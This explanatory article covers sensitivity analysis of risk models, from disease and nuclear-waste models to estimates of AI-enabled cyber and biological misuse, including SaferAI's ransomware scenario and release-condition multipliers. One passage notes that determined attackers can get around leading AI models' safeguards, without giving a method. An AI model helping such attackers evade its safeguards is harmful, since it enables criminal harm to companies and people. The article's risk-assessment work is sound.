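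The methods often give similar answers. In *Sensitivity analysis of infectious disease models*, Wu, Dhingra and colleagues compared five methods, including the PRCC and Sobol's method, on models of cholera and the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, and found that they identified similar influential inputs. Other models could still produce a conflict like the one in the predator-prey model. A scatterplot can reveal such a conflict and needs no extra model runs.

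### Avian influenza in dairy cattle

Fatoyinbo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) applied the method to H5N1 avian influenza, which has spread to dairy cattle. Their paper, *A mathematical model of HPAI transmission between dairy cattle and wild birds*, models infection passing among cattle, among wild birds, from birds to cattle, and through an environment that both contaminate. They drew 5,000 sets of values for ten inputs and calculated *R*₀ for each.

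The cattle recovery rate had the largest coefficient in magnitude, at −0.80, followed by cattle-to-cattle transmission at 0.77. The rate at which the virus disappears from the environment came third (−0.45), and transmission from the environment came fourth (0.30). The other six were below 0.2 in magnitude. Fatoyinbo and colleagues repeated the analysis with logarithmic sampling and with ranges 50% wider. The same two inputs still ranked highest, although the coefficients and the order of the weaker inputs changed.

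They then tested interventions on three of the inputs, starting from a baseline *R*₀ of 4.42.

| Input | PRCC | Change tested | *R*₀ after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle recovery rate | −0.80 | 75% increase | 2.56 |
| Cattle-to-cattle transmission | 0.77 | 75% reduction | 1.22 |
| Transmission from the environment | 0.30 | 75% reduction | 4.35 |

Reducing transmission between cattle had a larger effect than speeding up recovery, even though its PRCC was slightly smaller. This is partly because *R*₀ at the baseline is roughly proportional to the transmission rate divided by the recovery rate. Cutting transmission by 75% therefore divides *R*₀ by nearly four, while raising the recovery rate by 75% divides it by less than two. With changes of 25%, faster recovery lowered the peak number of infected cattle more (by 28%, against 21% for reduced transmission) but lowered *R*₀ less.

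The result for the environment seems stranger, since an input with a PRCC of 0.30 barely affected *R*₀. Under the formula, *R*₀ is at least as large as the reproduction number within either species, counting infections that pass through the environment. At the baseline values, this number is about 4.4 for cattle and 0.4 for birds, so cattle determine *R*₀, and nearly all of their infections come directly from other cattle. But if virus shedding by birds, virus survival and transmission from the environment are all at their highest, the number for birds reaches about 12. The PRCC includes such combinations because it uses the whole range of inputs, while the interventions all start from the baseline values, where the environment has little effect.

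### Measurements, equations and outcomes

Researchers can measure many of the inputs in these models. Engineers can measure the flow of a river, and veterinarians can test how long infected cattle shed virus, so they can use a high PRCC to decide where to collect data. But Iman and Helton warned that inputs often lack an adequate database, in which case the output's distribution has no strict meaning as a probability. Fatoyinbo and colleagues cite sources for several inputs, but their table gives none for cattle recovery or cattle-to-cattle transmission, the two most influential. Some inputs to an AI misuse estimate would be hard to measure even in a well-funded study, because they describe what people would do with an AI model that nobody has released yet.

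Epidemiologists can also check the sign of a coefficient against the model's equations. In the avian influenza model, more transmission between birds can never lower *R*₀, yet the PRCC for this transmission was −0.03, with a p-value of 0.02 and a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. Fatoyinbo and colleagues report this as a small negative association, but given the formula for *R*₀, it must be an accident of sampling.

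The same check works for the fraud model, but more attempts always mean more harm there only because the analyst chose to multiply the inputs. Biologists have independent reasons to think that faster recovery gives an infected animal less time to spread a virus, but analysts have much less evidence about how a higher score on a hacking benchmark changes the number of successful attacks. A coefficient with the expected sign may therefore only reproduce the analysts' assumption.

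Finally, epidemiologists can compare a model's output with what happened. *Modelling the impact and cost-effectiveness of the HIV intervention programme* describes how researchers studying sex workers in Ahmedabad, India, drew more than 10,000 sets of inputs. They kept only those that reproduced the observed prevalence of HIV in 2003 and of other sexually transmitted infections in 1999 and 2003, within the surveys' margins of error. They then looked for associations between inputs and outputs among those sets. This method removes sets that the surveys contradict, but the remaining ones may still be wrong because different combinations of inputs can produce the same prevalence.

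Nuclear waste engineers often have no such outcomes. Iman and Helton examined the salt model's results for up to 5,000 years ahead, which is too far to check against reality. A developer estimating the harm from an unreleased AI model is in a similar position. After release, incident records could rule out some input values, as the surveys did in Ahmedabad, but only if investigators can tell which incidents would have happened without the AI model.

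## Which uncertain inputs does an AI risk estimate contain?

An AI risk estimate usually combines a few measured inputs with many that experts estimate and some that the analyst assumes. The source of each input's range matters because the ranges affect the ranking.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published a detailed example for cyberattacks in December 2025. Its *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out six steps:

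1. Choose the scenarios to model.
2. Break each scenario into inputs.
3. Estimate the baseline risk, without AI.
4. Choose test results that indicate what an AI model can do.
5. Ask experts what each test result would mean for each input.
6. Fit distributions to the answers and simulate the total harm.

A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applies these steps to nine scenarios.

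### Scenarios and baseline risk

SaferAI defines a scenario by its attacker, target and type of attack. Combining existing lists of each gave 560 possible scenarios. The analysts narrowed these to nine by favouring attacks that had been common in the past and removing unrealistic combinations, near-duplicates and attacks in which they expected AI to make little difference.

In one of the nine, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a small or medium-sized company through a flaw in a web application. The group copies the company's data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. SaferAI's best estimates for the baseline are:

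10 groups × 200 attacks per group per year × 6.4% success × $0.8 million per success ≈ $102 million a year

Any AI these attackers use cannot solve even the easiest task in the chosen tests.

The 6.4% is the product of the success rates for a series of steps, from entering the network to encrypting the files. Public data on these steps are rare because attackers publish little about their failures and companies can report only the attacks they detect, so the analysts used indirect evidence. For the encryption step, they found a report that 58% of backups fail during recovery, and reasoned that an attacker who had reached this step would already control much of the network. They estimated a success rate of 80%, with a range of 60% to 90%.

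Damage per attack is better documented, but the sources disagree. For companies of all sizes, figures from the security company Sophos imply an average ransom payment of about $2 million, roughly four times the figure from Coveware, which handles ransomware incidents. For companies of the size in this scenario, Sophos reported $106,000. The analysts treated this as a median and multiplied it by the ratio of mean to median in an earlier survey, which gave a mean of $550,000. They assumed that 30% of victims pay, which gave an expected ransom of $165,000 per successful attack, with a range of $50,000 to $400,000. Recovery adds $650,000, with a range of $300,000 to $1.5 million.

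### From a test score to a capability level

SaferAI used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench contains tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains real software vulnerabilities for which companies had offered rewards. The analysts linked each input that AI might change to one of the two. They used BountyBench for the number of groups, the number of attacks and the early steps of an attack, and Cybench for most of the later steps and the damage.

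Some of these links are weak. Neither benchmark tests ransom negotiation, and the analysts acknowledge that ransom size may have little to do with either benchmark. They linked ransom size to Cybench because some Cybench tasks involve cryptography, and better encryption might strengthen the attacker's position.

The experts also needed a simple description of what an AI model can do, so SaferAI ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and described each capability level by the hardest task the model can solve. Real AI models do not solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. On BountyBench, the best system SaferAI knew of had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the analysts treated the system as able to solve tasks 1 to 14. It had solved only two of those, along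 with three much harder tasks.

This conversion adds an uncertainty that no expert's range covers. Another reasonable rule could place the same test results at a different level, which would change every input linked to BountyBench.

### What the experts estimated

For the ransomware scenario, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each input and benchmark task, they estimated the input's value if attackers had an AI model that could solve that task but no harder one. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. With ten inputs and five tasks per benchmark, each expert made 50 estimates, or 200 numbers. They then discussed their reasoning in an online workshop and made a second round of estimates.

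To reduce the work, SaferAI did not estimate AI's effect on steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. Those steps keep their baseline values however capable the AI model is.

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark task became harder. The scale may partly explain this, since a probability cannot exceed 1 but the number of attackers has no obvious upper limit.

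Another reason, judging by the workshop discussion, is that the quantities depend on how criminals would behave. Some experts argued that the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation is not technical. The LockBit operation, for example, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and AI does not remove that requirement. Others expected new groups to start on their own with old ransomware code. The experts also disagreed about whether existing groups would want to launch many more attacks, since this could attract attention.

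Experts with unusual views did not reliably give wider ranges. SaferAI calculated the rank correlation between the width of each expert's ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group's average. An expert who gives wider ranges when departing from the consensus would have a high correlation. The nine experts' correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some of these experts were probably too confident, although being far from the group does not make an expert wrong. Ranges that are too narrow would understate an input's importance. Some answers also appeared to be mistakes. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, seemingly without taking the baseline into account.

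Human experts estimated the effect of AI only in the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, SaferAI used simulated experts, which were copies of the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five invented professional profiles. One human cybersecurity expert checked their answers for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. They also disagreed less with one another than the human experts did, so the ranges for quantities in the other eight scenarios may well be too narrow.

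### From estimates to distributions

SaferAI fits a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, to each probability. For quantities, it uses a PERT distribution, which is defined by a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*. Its mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6. For example, if the number of groups is between 5 and 45 and most likely 10, the mean is 15.

Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random and draws every input from that expert's distributions. This preserves any tendency for an expert to be pessimistic about every input. The simulation includes only uncertainty from lack of knowledge, not chance in how individual attacks turn out.

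The table shows the resulting inputs for the ransomware scenario, using the simulated experts and the AI capabilities of late 2025. The last column is the 95th percentile divided by the 5th.

| Input | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 3.7 | 12 | 58 | 16 |
| Attacks per group per year | 71 | 215 | 588 | 8 |
| Overall probability of success | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% | 34 |
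| Recovery cost per attack | $0.28 million | $0.70 million | $1.84 million | 7 |
| Ransom per attack | $0.19 million | $0.63 million | $1.14 million | 6 |

The probability of success has the widest range here, even though the human experts disagreed more about quantities. This is partly because the simulated experts gave narrow ranges for quantities, but mainly because the overall probability is the product of the probabilities of many uncertain steps. No single step has a ratio above about 9. From the same simulation, an analyst could therefore rank the overall probability first if they treat it as one input, or the number of groups first if they rank each step separately.

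### Expected harm and the release multiplier

SaferAI's risk models assume that attackers have full access to the AI model. Developers can restrict access, however, and Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, include this in the calculation. They wanted a common measure for comparing the thresholds at which AI companies promise stronger safeguards, and chose expected harm. For each type of attack *j*, it is the same product of attempts per year (*N*), probability of success (*P*) and harm per success (*h*) as in the fraud example:

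*E*[*H*ⱼ] = *N*ⱼ × *P*ⱼ × *h*ⱼ

The harm due to AI is the increase over the baseline, added up over all types of attack:

Δ*E*[*H*] = Σ (*E*[*H*ⱼ] with AI − *E*[*H*ⱼ] without AI)

A multiplier, *s*, then adjusts the result for how the developer releases the AI model. It equals 1 for public access through an API, an interface that lets customers use the model while it runs on the developer's computers.

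Anterola and colleagues take their figure for the harm without AI from a 2026 study by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti. The figure is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The study reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined surveys of British businesses and American individuals with data on security spending. The total includes the cost of defence but not stolen intellectual property or damaged reputations. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, but much cybercrime goes unreported, so that number is better read as a lower bound.

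Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack, choosing the attempts, success rates and damages to match that total. Outside evidence supports only the total. They estimate that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year in harm if it were publicly available. This figure scales with the baseline, so the baseline's 90% range alone would put it anywhere from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion.

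The release multiplier has an even larger effect:

| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights (anyone can download the AI model) | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

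Where the table gives two multipliers, they apply to different types of attacker and do not express uncertainty. For example, vetting should exclude nearly all low-skilled criminals, but a state's agents could pose as legitimate customers. Each multiplier is meant to combine attackers' access, how much of the AI model's capability they retain, how fast they can use it and how often they escape detection, plus an allowance for leaks, but Anterola and colleagues chose the values and cite no source for them. They describe the multipliers as targets for auditors to check, not as measured properties of safeguards.

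The developer chooses the release condition, so it should not be an uncertain input. If an analyst sampled open weights and vetted access in the same simulation, the multiplier would probably rank highest, but only because the simulation mixed different decisions. It makes more sense to fix the release condition and give its multiplier a range. Anterola and colleagues do not provide such ranges, and they report their results as single values instead of simulated distributions.

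### The test score and the real success rate

The $67.9 billion figure also depends on the success rate of the added attacks on large companies. Anterola and colleagues set this rate at 60%, based on a test in which Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in six out of ten attempts.

The 60% is uncertain even as a test score. With only ten attempts, an exact 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 88%. The score also depends on how much computation the testers allow. In earlier tests on the same network, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text an AI model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

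A larger problem is that success in a test may not mean success against a real company. Anterola and colleagues also estimate the success rate by multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps, which gives 8.4%. They say the two figures estimate the same quantity but differ by about a factor of seven, and they don't resolve the conflict.

That factor mixes the effect of AI with the effect of testing, so it doesn't measure the gap between tests and reality. The step probabilities come from SaferAI's ransomware scenario, and those for collecting data (90%) and encrypting files (80%) match its baseline for attackers without AI. The 8.4% therefore seems to describe people attacking small companies without AI, while the 60% describes an AI model attacking a test network.

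Using 8.4% instead of 60% would lower the total only from $67.9 billion to about $52.4 billion. Most of the total comes from phishing and other common attacks, and Anterola and colleagues chose the success rates for those attacks without using this test. The test score is therefore a fairly minor input to the total, although it is the best-measured one.

### Typical inputs and their sources

The table below lists six inputs that a misuse estimate typically needs. The values come from SaferAI's ransomware scenario and from Anterola and colleagues.

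| Input | Source | Published value or range |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | Measured | 6 of 10 simulated attacks completed (26% to 88% from the number of attempts alone) |
| Gap between tested and real capability | Assumed, or left to the experts' judgment | No separate value in either risk model |
| Safeguard failure rate | Assumed | 100% in SaferAI's risk models; part of the release multiplier for Anterola and colleagues, with no range |
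| Number of misusers | Elicited, from simulated experts | 3.7 to 58 criminal groups |
| Uplift | Elicited for cyberattacks; measured in some biology trials | With AI, 18% to 93% success at entering a network, against a best estimate of 60% without it |
| Harm per incident | Estimated from surveys and industry reports | $0.3 million to $1.5 million for recovery, plus $50,000 to $400,000 in expected ransom |

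The range for uplift includes values below the baseline, which would mean that AI made attackers less successful.

Safeguard failure is fixed at 100% because SaferAI found that determined attackers could still get around the safeguards of leading AI models. The analysts note that a future version could multiply the harm by the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access. This probability could be one of the most important inputs for a developer with strong safeguards, but a sensitivity analysis can't show that until the input has a range.

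Biological weapons are harder to model than cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues note that sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that analysts cannot observe the number of attempts, the probability of success or the harm per success. Uplift can be partly measured. In trials by Anthropic, experts' scores for laboratory protocols were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5. The trials were small, and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals. A better protocol also does not translate directly into a higher chance of a successful attack, because someone would still have to obtain the materials, produce the agent and release it. For these reasons, Anterola and colleagues do not calculate an expected number of casualties.

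### Choices that never enter the ranking

A partial rank correlation coefficient can be calculated only for an input that varies across the samples. If the analyst fixes safeguard failure at 100%, its coefficient is undefined. If the analyst leaves out a whole scenario, there are no values to correlate. The ranking can therefore look complete while the most important assumption is missing from it.

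SaferAI acknowledges that its selection favours attacks that were common in the past. Experts had suggested newer possibilities, such as AI agents attacking autonomous vehicles with self-spreading AI programs. SaferAI argues that these are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That may be reasonable, but the estimate is untested. Within each scenario, the analysts also assigned zero probability to success by any route they had not modelled.

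In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) criticise risk assessments that cover only commonly cited hazards. They propose searching for others by working systematically through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world. They also propose estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. SaferAI's analysts object that this search can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. It also cannot guarantee a complete list, and Wisakanto and colleagues recommend a generous margin for unforeseen risks.

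The form of the equation is another such choice. For phishing, Anterola and colleagues start from 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 per success. They assume that AI adds 16 million attempts, of which 12% succeed, while the original 80 million still succeed 10% of the time. The added harm is $19.2 billion. If the original attackers also used AI and reached 12%, the added harm would be $35.2 billion. Both calculations use the same input values, so varying the inputs would not reveal the difference.

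Analysts can sometimes turn a choice of this kind into a number. Anterola and colleagues first assume that AI does not help defenders, then test what happens if better defences prevent 25%, 50% or 75% of the added harm from phishing and other common attacks. At 75%, the total falls from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. An analyst could sample that percentage along with the other inputs and rank it, but would first have to choose a range for it.

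## Does the largest coefficient mark the assumption that matters most?

The size of an input's PRCC does not measure how much that input contributes to the uncertainty in an estimate, although the input with the largest PRCC may well contribute the most. Even a large contribution does not guarantee that the input matters to a decision. A misuse model with four inputs is simple enough to show both points exactly. All of its figures are fictional.

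### A model with four inputs

The model estimates the deaths per year that an AI model would add through deliberate misuse:

annual deaths = *N* × *s* × *u* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of attempts per year, *s* is the share of attempts that get past the AI model's safeguards, *u* is the uplift (the probability of success that the AI model adds to such an attempt), and *h* is the number of deaths per success. The risk models in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* have the same general form.

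| Input | 90% range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year, *N* | 10 to 1,000 | 100 |
| Share past safeguards, *s* | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.032 |
| Added success probability, *u* | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0032 |
| Deaths per success, *h* | 1 to 1,000 | 32 |

Each of the four inputs has a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm is normally distributed. This suits quantities that an analyst knows only to within some factor. Each input's true value has a 5% chance of lying below its range and a 5% chance of lying above it. The inputs are independent of one another, which real inputs often are not.

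Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the variances of independent quantities add. The 90% range of a normal distribution spans 3.29 standard deviations, so the standard deviation of each logarithm is ln(high/low)/3.29. For *h*, this is 6.91/3.29 = 2.10, which gives a variance of 4.41. The variances for *N*, *u* and *s* are 1.96, 0.49 and 0.08, so the total is 6.94. Dividing each variance by the total gives that input's share of the variance in log deaths: 64% for *h*, 28% for *N*, 7% for *u* and 1% for *s*. These shares are the Hoffman and Gardner index that Hamby describes. The variance of the deaths themselves divides differently, because a few enormous values dominate it.

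The PRCCs for a very large sample also follow from these shares, in three steps.

The ordinary correlation *r* between the logarithm of an input and the logarithm of deaths is the square root of the input's share of the variance. For *s*, that is √0.0112 = 0.106.

Second, taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the values, so the rank correlation is the same for the logarithms as for the original quantities. For two normally distributed quantities with correlation *r*, a standard result gives the rank correlation:

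*ρ* = (6/π) · arcsin(*r*/2)

For *s*, this is 0.101.

Third, the analyst removes the effect of the other inputs. Because the inputs are independent, the ranks of the other three say nothing about the rank of *s*, and the first of the two regressions removes nothing. The second regression does remove something, namely the part of the output's ranks that the other three inputs explain. Helton and Davis (2001), in *Illustration of Sampling-Based Methods for Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis*, give the rule needed here. When inputs are independent, the share of variance that a regression explains with all of them, *R*², is the sum of the shares that each explains alone. Each of those is *ρ*², so *R*² = 0.613 + 0.264 + 0.065 + 0.010 = 0.952. After the other inputs' effects are gone, the variance left in the output's ranks is 1 − *R*² plus the input's own *ρ*², and therefore

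PRCC = *ρ* / √(*ρ*² + 1 − *R*²)

For *s*, this is 0.101/√(0.010 + 0.048) = 0.42.

| Input | Share of variance in log deaths | Rank correlation | PRCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* | 64% | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| *N* | 28% | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| *u* | 7% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| *s* | 1% | 0.10 | 0.42 |

### Coefficients are not shares

The PRCC ranks the four inputs correctly, but its values are a poor guide to how much they differ in importance. *N* scores nearly as high as *h*, though it accounts for less than half as much of the variance. *s* accounts for 1% of the variance but scores 0.42, which many readers would take as a sign of moderate importance.

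The 90% range for annual deaths runs from about 0.004 to 24, a factor of 5,800. Learning *h* exactly would reduce that factor to about 190, while learning *s* exactly would reduce it only to about 5,500.

The squared coefficients are not shares of the variance either, because they are 0.93, 0.85, 0.58 and 0.18, which add up to about 2.5 rather than 1. In the formula, the denominator for *s* includes its own contribution and the 4.8% of variance that no input explains, but leaves out the contributions of *h*, *N* and *u*. The contribution of *s* is small compared with those three, but not compared with the unexplained 4.8%.

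That unexplained 4.8% comes from the ranking, as in the eight-run example. Using logarithms instead of ranks would give every input a partial correlation of exactly 1, whatever its range. The four PRCCs differ only because ranks don't add up exactly, as logarithms do.

When the inputs are independent, the ordinary rank correlation is a better guide to each input's share of the variance than the partial rank correlation. The squared ordinary correlations here are 61%, 26%, 6% and 1%, close to the true shares. An analyst can calculate both measures from the same runs and report them side by side.

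The same gap appears in a published epidemic model. Hoare, Regan and Wilson (2008), in *Sampling and sensitivity analyses tools (SaSAT) for computational modelling*, simulated an outbreak of a new respiratory disease in which health officials isolate 75% of infectious people. They ran the model with 1,000 Latin hypercube samples of three inputs and compared the PRCCs for the total number of infections with variance shares. Hoare and colleagues report these results:

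| Input | PRCC | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Infectivity rate | 0.995 | 97.7% |
| Incubation period | −0.783 | 2.1% |
| Infectious period | −0.300 | 0.2% |

The incubation period accounts for only about 2% of the variance, but a reader who saw only the first column would probably conclude that it deserved serious study. Hoare and colleagues correctly describe the rankings as consistent. They also warn that PRCCs are useful for finding the most important inputs but not for measuring how much the output changes. Their standardised regression coefficients, which measure the change in the output in standard deviations, would have been less misleading. The coefficient for the incubation period is −0.146, and its square is 2.1%.

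### The ranges decide the order

As in the fraud example, doubling any input doubles the result, so the ranking depends only on the widths of the ranges. If every range had the same ratio between its ends, such as ten to one, each input would account for 25% of the variance and have a PRCC of 0.88.

The safeguards rank last because the range for *s* is narrow. Suppose that range came from a test in which 13 out of 400 attempts got past the safeguards. The observed rate is 3.3%, and a 90% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 5%. That interval covers only chance variation in the test. It leaves out the possibility that real misusers are more persistent than the testers, or that someone publishes a new way around the safeguards after release. An analyst who allowed for this might widen the range to between 1% and 10%, which has the same median. The PRCC for *s* would then rise from 0.42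 to 0.73 and tie with that for *u*, even though the safeguards themselves had not changed.

The top of the ranking depends just as much on the ranges. If an expert narrowed the range for deaths per success to between 10 and 100, with the same median, the number of attempts would move into first place, accounting for about 65% of the variance, and *h* would fall to 16%.

Variance shares have the same weakness, so switching to them does not solve the problem. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) cites earlier work in which changing the inputs' distributions changed the order of their Sobol indices.

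Whether this is a fault depends on the analyst's purpose. Marino and colleagues say that an analyst who wants to know how uncertain the output is should choose distributions that reflect what people know, while one who wants to explore how the model behaves can choose distributions that cover the possible effects. The first purpose is usually more relevant to a deployment estimate, and the resulting ranking reflects both how little someone claims to know about each input and how strongly the output responds to it. Repeating the ranking with a wider range is worthwhile for any input whose range came from a single test or expert. Widening the range for the safeguards raises their share of the variance from 1% to nearly 7%.

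### Ranks ignore rare disasters

The median simulated death toll is about 0.3 a year, but the mean is about 10. More than 90% of the draws fall below the mean. The worst 1% of draws, in which at least 145 people die each year, contribute 62% of the mean.

Suppose the analyst corrected an error by multiplying the deaths in the worst 1% of draws by ten. The expected number of deaths would rise from 10 to about 67 a year, but every draw would keep its rank, so none of the four PRCCs would change.

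*About the use of rank transformation in sensitivity analysis of model output* (Saltelli and Sobolʹ, 1995) lists robustness to long-tailed outputs among the advantages of ranks. This robustness helps keep the coefficients stable. With 1,000 runs of the four-input model, the least precise PRCC, the one for *s*, has a standard error of about 0.03. But the standard error of the mean number of deaths is as large as the mean itself, so the analyst may have a reliable ranking of the inputs and still have almost no idea of the expected harm.

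*Transformations and invariance in the sensitivity analysis of computer experiments* describes the related difficulty of interpreting results from transformed data on the original scale. The PRCC of 0.96 for *h* does not show whether moving up one rank in deaths adds a thousandth of a death or a thousand deaths.

The tail also depends on values that the expert never discussed. A range of 1 to 1,000 for *h* leaves a 5% chance of more than 1,000 deaths per success, and the lognormal distribution determines how large those values are. About two-thirds of the expected deaths come from that 5%. If the analyst capped *h* at 1,000, expected deaths would fall by half, to about 5 a year, but the four inputs would stay in the same order. The shape of the distribution above 1,000 is therefore one of the most important assumptions in the model, but it has no coefficient because the analyst does not vary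 it.

Many outputs are skewed like this. In the epidemic model, half of the simulated outbreaks infected 190 people or fewer, but the largest infected 501,263. Hoare and colleagues also sorted the runs into those above and below 100 infections and tested which inputs separated the two groups. An analyst of AI misuse could do the same with a threshold of, say, 100 deaths a year, which about 1.4% of the draws exceed. This focuses the analysis on severe outcomes, but it still treats 101 deaths and 100,000 deaths alike.

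### Yes-or-no outcomes shrink every coefficient

Some analysts would rather estimate the chance that any attack succeeds at all. The expected number of successes in a year is *N* × *s* × *u*, and the probability of at least one is very nearly

*p* = 1 − exp(−*N* × *s* × *u*)

At the median values, this is about 1%. Deaths per success no longer play any part, so the PRCC for *h* is zero.

The analyst can now do one of two things with each draw of the inputs. One is to record the probability *p*. The other is to simulate the year, using random numbers to decide whether an attack succeeds, and record 1 for yes or 0 for no. Both describe the same risk, but the coefficients are very different:

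| Input | PRCC with the calculated probability | PRCC with a simulated yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| *u* | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| *s* | 0.67 | 0.04 |

The coefficients in the second column are low partly because of chance. In most years with many attempts and high uplift, no attack succeeds, and occasionally one succeeds in a year with few attempts and low uplift. Ties lower the coefficients further, because only about 3% of the simulated years contain a success and the other 97% share one rank. With so many ties, no input could have a rank correlation above 0.30 with the outcome, even if it alone decided which years had a success.

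The coefficients keep their order in a large enough sample, but the smallest effects can't be detected in an ordinary one. With 1,000 runs, about 31 years would have a success, and a coefficient of 0.04 would not be statistically significant. It would need around 2,000 runs to reach the 5% threshold. Although the inputs completely determine the probability, an analyst might also conclude from the low coefficients that none of the inputs matters much.

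*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* shows the same effect in a small model of flood-type losses. A scatterplot clearly shows how losses depend on an uncertain input when the analysis averages over the random load on a protection system. The pattern is hard to see when the analysis also samples the load, because the points scatter widely, even though the average curve is the same.

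If there is a formula for the probability, as there is here, the analyst should use it. Otherwise, the analyst can average repeated runs of each draw. Marino and colleagues found that the need for averaging varies even within one model. They ran their tuberculosis simulation ten times with identical inputs. The standard deviation of the number of bacteria was 62% of the mean on day 30 but only 3.5% on day 500, so chance obscured the inputs' effects much more early in the infection than later. They also caution that an average describes the repeated runs well only if the results cluster around a single value.

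Averaging takes many simulated years when the event is rare. To estimate a 1% probability with a standard error of one tenth of its value, the analyst would need about 10,000 simulated years for every draw.

### What is worth learning

The value of research depends on the choice the developer faces, so a ranking by PRCC or by variance share may not show where research would be most useful.

Suppose the AI model would also prevent 20 deaths a year, for example by giving better medical advice, and the developer wants to save as many lives as possible. Misuse would cause 10 deaths a year on average, so the developer deploys. If deaths per success (*h*) were above about 565, which has a probability of about 8%, expected deaths from misuse would exceed 20 and the developer would not deploy. Knowing *h* before deciding would save 6.1 lives a year, averaged over its possible values. This is the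 expected value of partial perfect information for *h*. The value is 3.6 for *N*, 0.8 for *u* and 0.01 for *s*, so the inputs rank in the same order as they do by PRCC.

The order changes if the analyst instead ranks the inputs by the probability that learning each one would reverse the decision, which is 12% for *N*, 9% for *u* and 8% for *h*. Learning *h*, which previously ranked first, is the least likely of the three to change the developer's decision, but when it does, it prevents a much larger mistake.

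Suppose the developer will deploy in any case and only has to choose between two safety filters. The new one lets through a share *s* of attempts, with the same range as before and a mean of 3.3%. The older one lets through 3.5%, a figure the developer knows well from long use. The developer chooses the new filter because its mean is lower. The attempts, the uplift and the deaths per success are the same under both filters, so learning any of them cannot change the choice. Learning *s* can change it, because there is a 36% chance that *s* is above 3.5%, in which case the developer should switch to the older filter.

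| Input | PRCC | Lives saved per year by learning it before deciding whether to deploy | Lives saved per year by learning it before choosing a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* | 0.96 | 6.1 | 0 |
| *N* | 0.92 | 3.6 | 0 |
| *u* | 0.76 | 0.8 | 0 |
| *s* | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.9 |

For the second decision, the input with the smallest coefficient is the only one worth studying.

A similar case comes from Switzerland, where geologists compared three possible sites for a nuclear waste repository. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* describes an analysis of one criterion, the probability that erosion will expose the waste within a million years. Faster uplift of the rock raises this probability at all three sites, and uncertainty about the uplift rate explains a large share of the variance at each. Yet learning the rate would not change which site does best on this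 criterion, because Nördlich Lägern has the lowest probability of exposure whatever the rate is. The same was true of every other uncertain input. For this criterion, the decision-makers could stop collecting data on the model's inputs even though the probabilities remained uncertain.

Learning more about an input can also be valuable even if that input doesn't affect the estimate for the preferred option. In an invented example from the same article, a buyer chooses between three protection systems that cost €13 million, €15 million and €17 million. The middle one has the lowest expected total of costs and losses. But learning the strength of the cheapest system is worth the most, €459,000, because the buyer should switch to that system if it is stronger than expected. A sensitivity analysis of losses under the middle system would give the cheapest system's strength a coefficient of zero.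 A developer who runs a risk model only for its planned release could likewise miss what would be useful to learn about the alternatives.

How much an assumption matters also depends on how close the decision is. In a study of a proposed flood basin on the Danube, the expected benefits were €48.5 million and the costs €41.8 million. Indirect flood damage was the most influential of three selected inputs, with a variance share of 34% and an information value of €215,000. When the analysts lowered the annual discount rate from 2% to 1%, future benefits counted for more, and the expected net benefit rose from about €7 million to €28 million. The variance shares did not change, but the information value of every input fell to practically zero because the basin was now worth building under almost any assumption.

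According to the documentation for mogp-emulator, a statistics package, variance shares measure the value of information in one special case, when the decision is simply to estimate the output. So *h* is the right assumption to study first for an analyst whose only task is to report log deaths, with a penalty that grows with the square of the error, but not for a developer choosing a filter.

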